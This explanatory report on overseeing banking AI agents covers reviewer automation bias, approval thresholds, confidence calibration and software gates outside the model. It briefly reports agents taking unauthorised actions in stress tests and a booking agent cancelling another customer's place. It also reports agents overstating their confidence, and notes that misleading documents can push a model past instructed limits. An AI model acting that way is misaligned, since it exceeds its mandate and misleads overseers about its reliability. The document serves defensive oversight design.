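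The officers added less at peak hours and around public holidays, which Chen and colleagues treat as signs of fatigue. They also added less when they asked for figures the AI had already processed, which the paper treats as a sign of distrust. Measures of fatigue and distrust were associated with losses of roughly 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points of the amount lent. These are correlations, and busy periods may bring in different borrowers. The comparison also excludes every applicant the officers turned down.

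Asking for the evidence again would be more useful in card disputes than in lending, because a disputes reviewer can check the courier's record to see whether anyone signed. A loan officer is unlikely to do better than a model that uses more than 20,000 variables to predict whether a stranger will repay.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, ran a field experiment on loan evaluation using an algorithm that was already highly accurate. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen corrections, and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators who could see the main factors behind each recommendation did not disagree much more often than the others, but they chose better cases to dispute, typically those where the factors contradicted one another. Evaluators and the algorithm working together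 reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad loans.

Bank staff can also ignore good advice and still fail to prevent harm. In 2023, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for either a loan or a job. Two-thirds saw an AI's grades, and the researchers paid everyone according to how a chosen applicant performed.

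Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were as likely to follow an AI that used gender and nationality as one that did not, although the researchers had told them which kind they were using. When the AI's grades favoured men and Germans, participants' choices shifted against women and Italians. This was an online exercise with small payments, so it is weaker evidence about daily work than the lending data, but it shows that reviewers can disagree with an AI often without providing useful oversight.

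A reviewer can also make a decision more persuasive without making it better. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), Yang, Bauer and colleagues gave bankers at a large German savings bank the final say over AI investment advice. The bankers changed the type of advice, but its average quality did not fall. Customers were more likely to follow advice when they knew a banker had been involved, mainly because they felt more emotional trust. That trust left customers better off in the experiment, but a reviewer's name on a letter refusing a valid claim might persuade the customer to give up.

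Findings from lending apply only partly to fraud or money-laundering alerts. A lender eventually learns which borrowers defaulted, and a customer whose refund never arrives will usually complain. When an agent wrongly closes a money-laundering alert, nobody may ever report the mistake, so the reviewer gets little feedback on wrong closures among the many that appear correct.

### How often people approve what agents propose

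The most detailed figures on approval habits come from programming, where agents ask permission to run commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Of these users, 62% have used a mode that skips permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a common type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this problem approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

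As users gain experience, they let agents run without approvals more often, but they also interrupt them more. According to Resilient Cyber, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Blockchain News reports that experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

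Experienced users may therefore have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. People who already trusted the agent may also have been more likely to reach 750 sessions. Watching is often good enough for code because a programmer can restore an earlier version, but a disputes reviewer who stopped approving each step would usually spot an error only after the refund had posted.

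Measuring what reviewers miss requires knowing which proposals are wrong. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do a coding exercise and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Testers caught the command in 143 sessions (13.6%).

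The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness may explain the fall, but part of it could reflect which testers got that far, since people who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

If disputes reviewers did no better than the testers, they would catch about three of the month's 20 wrong large refunds and save £2,700 of the £20,000. There are two reasons not to treat this as a forecast. Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which caught 89% of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose.

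Research suggests that reviewers are less prone to automation bias when they are experts doing work that suits their jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias used experts on work that suited their jobs. Three of the nine found bias under similar conditions, but much less of it.

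Experience with the task may also help reviewers catch AI errors. In a military identification exercise, West Point cadets were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on easy cases. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimates that their odds of doing so were about 60% lower, after controlling for age, sex, attitudes to AI and performance in practice rounds. The cadets differ from the public in both training and selection, so the comparison does not show which of the two a bank should copy.

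Reviewers may catch fewer errors as an agent improves. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, argues that people have less reason to stay attentive when an AI gets better, and tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters reviewing 44 résumés. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, recruiters screened less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much. If a software update cut the disputes agent's error rate from 2% to 1%, but its reviewers went from catching half the errors to none, the bank would lose as much money as before.

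### Speed, partial views and overload

Szpruch and colleagues doubt that people can keep up with every step of a high-tier agent's work, so they would have staff spend more time designing workflows, setting thresholds and examining monitoring results. Goss, Ilyasov and colleagues, writing for Deloitte, also argue that putting a person at every step may be insufficient or even counterproductive. They expect poor screens and unclear explanations to encourage rubber-stamping, especially in high-volume work.

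The Deloitte article includes no measurements of reviewers, but Anthropic's figures are consistent with its argument. The objections are strongest against a bank that sends everything to a person. If the bank sent only the 48 large refunds a day, one employee could spend ten minutes on each instead of one, and three employees could spend half an hour on each, as the Chinese loan officers did.

Speed is a bigger problem when a person has to intervene while the system keeps running. The Parliament Magazine describes a fatal 2018 crash in which a self-driving car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision. The disputes agent stops before it asks for review, and most customers can wait an hour for a refund. Agents that block suspicious card payments in real time cannot wait for a reviewer, so a review point may be impossible and the bank would have to rely on software limits.

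Giving reviewers more time may not be enough. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes earlier evidence on time pressure and automation bias as ambiguous and suggests that the effect depends on the task. How reviewers use the time probably matters more, and the bank can influence that through the design of the review screen.

A screen that shows only the agent's explanation may make reviewers over-rely on the agent. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can have this effect, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the whole task alone. For example, "The evidence strongly supports the customer" gives the reviewer nothing to check, while "The courier has no signature for 3 March" takes a few seconds to confirm if the courier's record is shown beside it.

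This fits the lending experiments, in which evaluators could compare the machine's reasons with case information. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at an Asian microloan company made much better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and machine explanations.

Different displays can also expose different mistakes. In *Credit where credit is due*, the UK regulator, the FCA, asked consumers to find errors in AI-assisted credit decisions. Listing the data the AI had used made wrong inputs harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, according to AFIA's *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*. Bank reviewers may respond differently, so the disputes team should test its screen on known errors of both kinds before relying on it.

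Refusing an agent's proposed action should take a reviewer no more effort than approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If the disputes team can approve a refund with one click but has to fill in a form to refuse it, its process has the same bias. The team could ask for a short reason in both cases.

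Another remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the agent's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods that reduce over-reliance. The disputes screen would show the evidence and reveal the proposal only after the reviewer enters a decision. This takes longer because the reviewer does the whole task, so the team might use it for the largest refunds and a random sample of the rest. It also records how often the reviewer and the agent independently agree.

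Human review points do not help if staff do not feel able to refuse what the AI proposes. TechDispatch (2025), a European data-protection briefing, lists two common mistakes about oversight: assuming that operators have the authority to decide, and that they have a working way to override the system. In follow-up interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI and more feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

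Targets can undermine a reviewer's authority too. Chen and colleagues found that officers added less value when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on loan quality as well. Personal ties and pressure to meet targets then did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the AI did more. A disputes manager who rewards speed is likely to get quick approvals. Punishing every missed error may lead tired reviewers to refuse valid claims to protect themselves.

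### Telling careful review from rubber-stamping

A high approval rate may mean that reviewers are careless or that the agent is usually right. If 2% of proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves the other 98%. The table shows how four hypothetical reviewers would handle the month's 1,000 large refunds.

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Wrong refunds stopped (of 20) | Valid refunds refused |
|---|---|---|---|
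| Makes no mistakes | 98% | 20 | 0 |
| Catches half the errors and refuses 1% of valid refunds | 98% | 10 | about 10 |
| Refuses 2% of refunds at random | 98% | fewer than 1 | about 20 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four have the same approval rate, although one makes no errors and another is guessing. Anthropic's 97% is just as hard to interpret without knowing how many requests deserved refusal, and Anthropic says most were probably routine. The figure is worrying because of the separate test with planted commands.

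In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues that a review point may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if people seldom intervene. He wants banks to collect evidence on where reviewers catch material problems, change the proposed action or only cause delay. A reviewer who stops one £50,000 error a year may be worth having, but the bank cannot tell that reviewer from an inattentive one by counting approvals.

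Rechecking approved refunds is an obvious but slow way to test reviewers. If reviewers caught half of the 20 errors and refused nothing else, 10 wrong refunds would remain among 990 approvals. A random sample of 100 approvals would contain about one of them on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of containing none, so a sample with no errors would be weak evidence of how well the reviewers catch them.

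Planted test cases are much more efficient because the bank knows the right answer to each. The disputes team could build 20 a month from old claims with invented customers and add them to the queue. The refund system would discard any that a reviewer approved. The cases should cover different failures: a wrong amount, a signature from another address, a duplicate claim and a forged document. If reviewers also check refusals, some cases should have the agent refusing a valid claim. The team also needs cases in which the agent is right, to catch reviewers who refuse too much.

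Twenty cases are enough to reveal a serious problem but not to rank individual staff. If reviewers caught 10 of them, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. If they still caught half after five months and 100 cases, the range would narrow to between 40% and 60%. Planting errors also doubles the number of errors reviewers see, which may keep them more alert. That is useful, but their catch rate might fall if the tests stopped.

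The system's records can give earlier warning of poor reviewing. If a reviewer approves a refund in five seconds without opening the courier's record, they cannot have checked it. If the catch rate on planted cases drops late in the day, shorter shifts may help. Having a second reviewer decide the same claims without seeing the first decision can show whether refusals are based on evidence or personal taste. Reading time is the easiest of these measures to fake, because a reviewer can leave a document open while doing something else.

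The bank should decide in advance how it will respond to a poor test result. If reviewers catch only three of 20 planted errors, the owner might change the screen, send fewer cases to each person or restrict the agent to smaller refunds. If the agent's tier depends on human approval, the bank should also reassess the tier after a failed test.

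## How approval thresholds are set

The card-disputes team sends refunds over £300 to a reviewer and lets the agent post the rest. That £300 is its approval threshold, the value above which an action needs a person's approval. A threshold can also be a risk score or some other condition. The team can derive a sensible threshold from the agent's error rate, the share of errors its reviewers catch and the cost of their time. But this calculation covers only losses the bank can measure in money, so the team also needs triggers that do not depend on the amount.

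### What can trigger approval

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. Users might also set their own limits, for example on purchases above a certain amount. Pan's examples in The Business Times are closer to banking: a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty. The table applies these ideas to the disputes agent and adds vulnerable customers and low confidence as triggers.

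| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A refund over £300 | Many small errors |
| New recipient | The original account has closed and the customer names another | Fraud through an account the bank already knows |
| Irreversible action | A letter refusing a claim | Reversible errors that nobody notices |
| Vulnerable customer | The customer's file records a recent bereavement | Customers who have not told the bank |
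| Low confidence | The agent reports a low chance of being right | Confident mistakes |
| Unusual pattern | A fifth claim in a month from someone who had never made one | A fault that produces normal-looking refunds |

A value trigger is the easiest to enforce because the refund system already holds the amount. The other triggers depend on what the bank has recorded, and software cannot detect an unusual claim until it has enough ordinary ones to compare it with.

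An earlier approval should not permanently exempt similar actions from review. IMDA describes how Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can require fresh approval for a suspicious command even if it resembles one the user has already allowed. A bank could treat payees the same way. A supplier it has paid every month for years is no longer a new recipient, but a person should still review an invoice for ten times the usual amount.

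Some triggers need not stop the agent. Under SAFR, a framework for agents' actions backed by Singapore's central bank, the software can execute an action, reject it, send it to a person, or let it proceed but flag it for monitoring, according to Fintech News Singapore. The disputes team might hold every refund to a new account but only flag a customer's third small claim in a month.

### The break-even value

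Suppose the agent proposes a refund of value *V*, and the probability that it is wrong is *p*. If nobody reviews it and the bank later recovers a share *r* of the money it wrongly pays out, the expected loss is *p* × *V* × (1 − *r*). Reviewers who catch a share *q* of errors prevent that share of the loss. If one review costs *c*, it pays when:

*p* × *q* × *V* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

Rearranging this gives the lowest value worth reviewing:

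*V* > *c* ÷ (*p* × *q* × (1 − *r*))

The disputes agent gets 2% of refunds wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, a five-minute review costs £4, and the bank recovers nothing later, a review saves more than it costs on average when the refund is above £4 ÷ (0.02 × 0.6), or about £333. The team rounds this threshold down to £300, so reviewing a refund between the two figures loses at most 40p on average.

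| | Refunds over £300 | Refunds up to £300 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews a month | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Cost of reviewing them | £4,000 | £36,000 |
| Loss avoided | £12,000 | £4,320 |
| Net result | £8,000 gain | £31,680 loss |

The rule extends the standard cost-loss model, in which review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss it prevents. That model assumes that review always works, which would put the disputes team's threshold at £200. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the model to decisions about whether to review an answer, citing work from as early as 1977. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) develops a related rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar's rule accounts for reviewers' effectiveness, cost and capacity, but the work is theoretical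 and reports no measurements.

The threshold is sensitive to all four inputs, and the team is unlikely to know any of them precisely.

| Change to one input | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | £333 |
| Reviewers catch 30% of errors | £667 |
| Reviewers catch 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers | £1,471 |
| The agent's error rate rises to 4% | £167 |
| The agent's error rate falls to 1% | £667 |
| The bank later recovers 45% of its losses | £606 |
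| Each review takes ten minutes and costs £8 | £667 |

Under this rule, the bank reviews fewer refunds when its reviewers are worse at catching errors. This is financially correct, because a review costs £4 even if it catches nothing. Reviewers no better than Anthropic's testers would cost more than they saved, even on the large refunds. But raising the threshold does not prevent wrong refunds, which would still cost the bank £20,000 a month.

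Before raising the threshold, the team should work out what better review would be worth. Improving the catch rate from 30% to 60% would prevent another £6,000 of losses a month, or £6 for each large refund. Five minutes of review costs £4, so the bank could give reviewers up to seven and a half more minutes per refund and still break even on the change. If more time and a better screen do not help, the owner could limit the agent to smaller refunds.

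### Why stated confidence needs calibration

So far, every refund has had the same 2% chance of being wrong. If the team could tell which refunds were riskier, it could review only those. An obvious way to tell is to have the agent report how confident it is in each answer.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive that an agent should escalate a case to a person when its probability of being right falls below 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). For a £1,000 refund and a £4 review, this threshold is 99.6%. Their model assumes the person is always right. If reviewers catch 60% of errors, the threshold is about 99.3% for a £1,000 refund and 83% for a £40 one, so using a single threshold for all refunds would be a mistake.

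These cut-offs work only if the stated confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. The confidence that agents report usually isn't calibrated. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded at only 22% of their tasks. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks that included loan approval, inferring each model's confidence from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 66% of the combinations of model and condition. Several of those models are now old, but the disputes team would still need evidence that its own agent is calibrated, even if it uses a newer model.

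Even a small bias matters when the cut-off is so high. If the disputes agent reported 99.5% confidence on every large refund but was right on 98% of them, the bank would review none of them under a 99.3% cut-off. It would lose the £8,000 a month it gains from those reviews.

To calibrate the agent, the team can run it on settled claims whose correct outcomes are known, group its answers by stated confidence and calculate the percentage of each group that was right. If the agent was right on 90% of the claims where it reported 98% confidence, the software should treat a future 98% as 90%. The team should do this separately for each type of claim, because an overall average can hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average confidence in the study was close to its accuracy only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Its confidence was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan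 cases and 27 points too high on one group of content-moderation cases.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that uncalibrated confidence scores can still help to rank cases by risk, even though they are not probabilities. How and when the team asks for an estimate also affects its quality. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by prompting models to look for bugs, and estimates that agents made before starting a task tended to separate successes from failures better than later ones.

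IMDA suggests that approval requests could include a confidence score. An uncalibrated score could do harm, because a reviewer who reads "99% confident" has another reason to approve without checking.

Telling an agent in its instructions how bad errors are is not a reliable substitute for a threshold in software. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating. One small model then decided correctly whether to escalate only 64% of the time, up from 62%, although it reached 79% when it could also reason at length. After special training, it scored 100% when given the accuracy rate it needed for the calculation and about 84% without it.

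The break-even rule also applies to any other warning sign used to trigger review. Reviewing £40 refunds covers its cost only if at least one in six of those a trigger selects is wrong, more than eight times the normal error rate. A weak trigger adds work and prevents little loss. Five triggers that each selected a different 2% of small refunds would send reviewers another 900 cases a month, almost doubling their work.

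### What the formula leaves out

A reviewer who refuses a valid £1,000 refund costs the customer £1,000, but the bank's accounts show a saving. If reviewers refused 1% of valid large refunds, about ten customers a month would lose £9,800 between them. The bank can include the work of handling any resulting complaints in the cost of review. If each wrongful refusal led to £50 of such work, the average review would cost about 49p more and the threshold would rise to £374. This counts only the bank's costs, not the customers' losses, so the team should also report wrongful refusals separately. Lonkar recommends counting the correct outputs that reviewers change unnecessarily, as well as the errors they catch or miss.

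A value threshold on refunds cannot catch the agent's wrongful refusals, so the team needs a separate trigger based on the amount the customer claimed. If the law entitles a customer to have a person reconsider a decision, the bank must also provide that review however little it saves, even for a £15 claim.

The formula treats each error as separate, but one mistake may cause others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a term for errors that spread. If *a* is the share of actions the agent takes without review, *c* the cost of a review, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *β* the strength of the spread, the average cost per action is:

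*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

When errors do not spread (*β* is zero), the cheapest policy is to review every action if the harm *h* is greater than the cost of review *c*, and otherwise to review none. When errors do spread, it can be cheapest to review only some actions. In one example, where the harm is about a third of the cost of review, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review.

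For the disputes agent's small refunds, *h* is 80p and *c* is £4. Even if reviewers caught every error, reviewing some of these refunds would be worth the cost only if *β* were above 2, meaning that each unreviewed action would do more than three times as much harm if none were reviewed. That seems unlikely while the agent handles each claim separately. It would be more plausible if the agent used its past decisions as precedents, because one wrong refund could then lead to more.

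A faulty update causes a different kind of linked error. If it made every refund wrong, review would be worth its cost for any refund over £6.67, but the team's threshold would still be based on a 2% error rate. The daily queue of large refunds offers some protection, because reviewers who catch 60% of errors would have only a 1% chance of missing five in a row and would probably notice the problem early in the day. They would not notice a fault that affected only refunds below the threshold.

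### Split payments, running totals and second approvals

A fixed threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. A fraudster who learns that the bank checks refunds over £300 can claim £299 for each of several purchases. The agent may also split a payment even when no one is attempting fraud, for example by treating each item in an order as a separate claim.

The usual way to catch a series of payments that each fall below the threshold is to apply the threshold to running totals as well as to single payments. A refund system could require approval for any refund that would take a customer's total over the past 30 days above £300. A daily total alone would let someone who claimed £299 every day receive £8,970 in 30 days without approval. A rolling period is better than a calendar month because it has no reset date to exploit. The reviewer should see all the refunds in the total, since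 the latest may look reasonable on its own.

Totals per recipient also catch cases where several customers' refunds go to the same account. The disputes agent normally pays only the account that made the original payment, so these totals matter more for an agent that pays suppliers. Invoices from ten apparently separate companies may all name the same bank account.

A daily total covers all customers together. The disputes agent normally posts about £17,000 of small refunds a day, so the team could require approval for each further refund once the total reaches £20,000. If a fault paid every small refund twice, the total would reach that limit a little over halfway through the day, after about £10,000 of duplicate payments. But a daily total would not reveal a fault that sent the usual amount of money to customers with invalid claims. It would also need adjusting for busy periods such as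 January, when more people dispute Christmas purchases. (A hard cap, which stops the agent instead of asking for approval, is a separate control.)

IMDA's guide gives an example of setting such a total. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the company declares a ceiling for the whole bank transfer, equal to base salaries plus a margin. The disputes team's refunds are less predictable, but it could similarly add a margin to past refund totals for similar days.

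For the largest payments, the bank can require two people to approve. If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. The second review adds 24 percentage points and is worth paying for on payments above about £833. But two colleagues with the same training and the same screen will tend to miss the same errors. If the second catches only a quarter of what the first missed, the break-even value rises to £2,000. A reasonable policy would be no routine review up to £300, one reviewer up to £2,000 and two above that, with the second unable to see the first one's decision.

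### The cost and capacity of review

Human oversight can cost a bank more than running the agent's software. According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, oversight accounts for 70% to 75% of the variable cost of a banking customer-service agent. Tokens, the units suppliers use to charge for a language model's work, account for 20% to 25%. McKinsey cites its own analysis for these figures but does not explain how it calculated them. It also expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of an agent's runs in customer onboarding. The disputes team reviews 10% of claims.

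If McKinsey's cost shares applied to the disputes agent, its £4,000 of review would imply about £1,200 of token costs, or 12p a claim. Reviewing all 10,000 claims would raise oversight to well over 90% of variable costs. Oversight can take a high share of variable costs without being wasteful. In McKinsey's example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, yet the total cost per customer falls from about $50–150 to $10–30.

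McKinsey also says banks could more than halve their agents' running costs through measures such as using cheaper models and checking samples instead of every output, according to ANI's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*. It cautions that in regulated work, reducing checks is a compliance and risk decision as well as a technical one. The owner should therefore not be able to raise a threshold just to meet a cost target.

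At five minutes each, reviewing 1,000 refunds a month takes 83 hours, about half of one employee's time. Reviewing 10,000 takes 833 hours. Five full-time reviewers working 21 eight-hour days have 840 hours, which leaves less than seven to spare. If one of them missed a day, the team would need more than a month to clear the backlog.

More reviews can also make each one less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable as the number of cases rises, so the best threshold depends partly on how many cases it sends for review. If the disputes team reviewed every refund and its catch rate fell from 60% to 40%, it would avoid £10,880 of loss a month. Reviewing only the large refunds avoids £12,000 a month at a tenth of the cost.

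*Queue & AI* (2026) also includes in the cost of each review the extra time that other work spends waiting. If each five-minute check caused £2 of harm by delaying other claims, the full cost of a review would be £6 and the threshold £500. During a temporary backlog, borrowing trained staff may make more sense than changing the threshold.

When reviewers cannot handle every case above the threshold, they should start with the cases where review is expected to save the most money, rather than work in order of arrival. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that this is the cheapest policy when capacity is limited to a fixed number of reviews, provided reviewers stop once the next review would cost more than it is expected to save. For example, if review prevents 60% of expected losses, a £400 refund with a 10% chance of being wrong should come before a £1,000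 refund with a 2% chance, because reviewing it avoids an expected loss of £24 instead of £12. The team would still have to move a claim up the queue as its legal deadline approached.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no approver can be reached, but an unanswered refund request should stay on hold rather than be treated as refused.

### When to raise or lower a threshold

Some published numbers that look like approval limits measure something else, so a bank cannot simply copy them. According to a Reuters story in Mint, McKinsey surveyed retail banking customers, and those who would let a bank's agent carry out a financial task would cap its autonomous approvals at $500. That figure reflects customers' preferences about their own money, not a limit set by a bank. ANI mentions a bank that required at least 80% accuracy and 70% consistency when it tested AI on customer onboarding.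 Those are minimum test results, and a refund agent that was right only 80% of the time would need review for refunds of about £33 or more. Neither IMDA's guide nor the Financial Stability Board's draft specifies an amount.

Even a real approval threshold from another bank would be a poor guide without the figures used to set it. All else being equal, a bank whose agent makes half as many errors should have a threshold twice as high.

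The disputes team could justify raising its threshold if the agent's error rate falls or the bank gets better at recovering money, but it needs a lot of data to show either. If a full check of 200 claims finds two errors, the true error rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 3.6%, which does not rule out the original 2%. Ten errors in 1,000 claims would narrow the range to about 0.5% to 1.8%. Finding no errors does not prove that the agent makes none, as Lonkar also shows. After 300 claims in a row without an error, the error rate could still be as high as 1%.

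The checks must also cover the claims that the change would affect. If reviewers see only refunds over £300, the bank learns little about how often smaller ones are wrong. The team could send a random 2% of small refunds for approval, which would be 180 reviews a month at a cost of £720. These reviews would cost more than the losses they prevented, but would give the team more than 1,000 results in six months. For large refunds, the team should add an estimate of the errors reviewers missed, based on their results on planted test cases.

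Lowering a threshold needs less evidence than raising it because a mistake is easier to correct. The team should lower it when errors increase, when a faster payment method makes money harder to recover, or when claims start to cluster just under £300. After a supplier updates the language model, the old error rate no longer applies, so the team could review more refunds until it has new test results. A long queue is not a good reason to raise the threshold, nor is a low catch rate unless the team has already tried to improve its reviews.

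Software could adjust the threshold automatically as conditions change, but banks may not be ready for that. In his Business Times article, Pan recalls asking an executive at a large international bank about changing an agent's mandate in real time. The executive called the question difficult and said it needed more analysis. As with risk tiers, the disputes team could make the threshold easier to tighten than to loosen. Software could lower it immediately, but the owner and the second line would have to agree before anyone raised it.

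## Runtime limits enforced outside the model

An approval threshold protects the bank only if the agent cannot post a £900 refund without approval. The disputes team could write the £300 rule into the agent's prompt, or the bank could put it in software that every refund must pass through. The software check is a runtime constraint, a limit enforced while the agent runs by software it cannot control. The same software can cap total refunds, require steps to follow a set order or stop the agent altogether.

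### Why an instruction is not a limit

A language model processes its prompt as text alongside the customer's emails and the merchant's documents, and all of this text influences its output. The model will usually follow an instruction to seek approval for refunds above £300. But no part of the model checks every refund against that limit and blocks larger ones, so a misleading document or an unusual claim can lead it to issue a larger refund without approval. Szpruch and colleagues therefore call such instructions advisory.

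They also doubt that a second language model can do the checking, because it would assess whether a proposal looks reasonable rather than whether it meets an exact rule. The model might approve a well-written case for a £310 refund, whereas code that compares 310 with a limit of 300 gives the same answer every time.

A rule is also useless if the system receiving the request does not enforce it. SC Media's commentary *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The gym presumably meant members to cancel only their own bookings, but its booking system did not check who was cancelling, so the agent cancelled the place of the person ahead of him and could not restore it. The commentary also reports that agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs by Britain's AI Security Institute.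 Those runs were stress tests, so they do not give a rate for ordinary bank work.

The check therefore has to sit between the agent and the bank system that carries out the action. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit applies rules before each tool call, but it runs in the same process as the agent. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that other code in that process could in principle bypass the rules. The paper's design puts the rules in a separate program that controls the only routes to models, tools and storage.

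For card refunds, the equivalent is a gate that holds the only credentials the refund system accepts. If the agent still has a login from testing, it can bypass the gate, so security staff should try to bypass it this way before launch.

### One refund through the gate

Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026), in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance*, describe such a gate in detail. Their principle is that working out what to do should not give an agent the power to do it. Suppose the disputes agent concludes that a customer should get back £450 for a booking the hotel cancelled. The agent cannot call the refund system and can only fill in a structured proposal with the action, amount, recipient, payment route, its own identifier, its model version and the sources it used. The agent's reasons accompany the proposal to help staff diagnose mistakes later, but they do not affect the gate's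 decision.

The gate first checks the agent's identity. The agent must be registered and active, with a named owner and card refunds as a declared purpose. A valid digital key is not enough, because it shows which credential sent the request but not what the bank meant that credential to do.

The gate next checks the mandate, the bank's approved statement of what the agent may do and until when. It also checks the policy version. If the disputes team tightened its refund rules on Monday and the proposal relies on the previous Friday's rules, the gate blocks it.

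The gate then checks that the refund does not exceed the disputed payment, goes to the account that paid, and fits within the day's remaining allowance. Because £450 is over £300, it also checks for a reviewer's approval of this exact proposal.

Gong and colleagues write the decision as a function:

*C*(*I*, *G*, *A*, *P*ᵥ, *Q*, *S*ₜ, *H*) = permission or refusal, with a reason code

*I* is the proposal, *G* its link to a registered agent and accountable owner, *A* the mandate, *P*ᵥ the policy version, *Q* the record of input quality, *S*ₜ the state of accounts and limits at that moment, and *H* any human approval. The agent's confidence is not an input. The reason code identifies the rule behind each refusal or escalation, so staff do not have to rely on the agent's account of what happened.

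A successful proposal receives a single-use permission, which the refund system checks for itself before paying. The permission must be genuine, unexpired and unused, and it must match the hash of the proposal. The hash serves the same purpose as the saved instruction in Tallam's design, so the refund system rejects any later change to the amount or recipient. The system marks the permission as used in the same operation that posts the refund, because a crash between two separate operations could leave a paid refund with a permission that still worked.

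PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* reports that corporate finance chiefs are moving payment approval outside the agent and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. The emerging rule is that no person or software should be able to request, approve and execute the same payment.

The last stage is a record that joins the proposal, the rules applied, the approval and the refund system's receipt. Gong and colleagues keep a case open until there is evidence that the other side has delivered and the accounts reconcile. If something doesn't match, the record shows how long the problem has existed, when to escalate it and who may write off the money. A receipt for the hotel refund proves that the bank sent £450, but the team would also want to know that the money reached the customer's account.

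### SAFR, the framework backed by Singapore's central bank

MAS published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa helped to write it, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. The white paper is not binding, and Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it does not indicate what future guidance will require.

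SAFR has four components, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* sets out:

- **Agent identity** matches each proposed action to a registered agent before any other check.
- **The controls repository** holds the bank's rules, drawn from its policies, regulation, product terms and customers' own instructions.
- **The disposition engine** compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
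- **The audit log** records every decision in a form that nobody can alter unnoticed.

The components pass each other a structured record, called the governance envelope, which contains what the agent intends to do, why, and the supporting evidence. For the disputes agent, the engine might execute a £40 refund, escalate the £450 one and deny any refund to an account unconnected with the claim. Under "observe", someone looks at the flagged action only after the money has left, so a bank should count this outcome as ex-post review.

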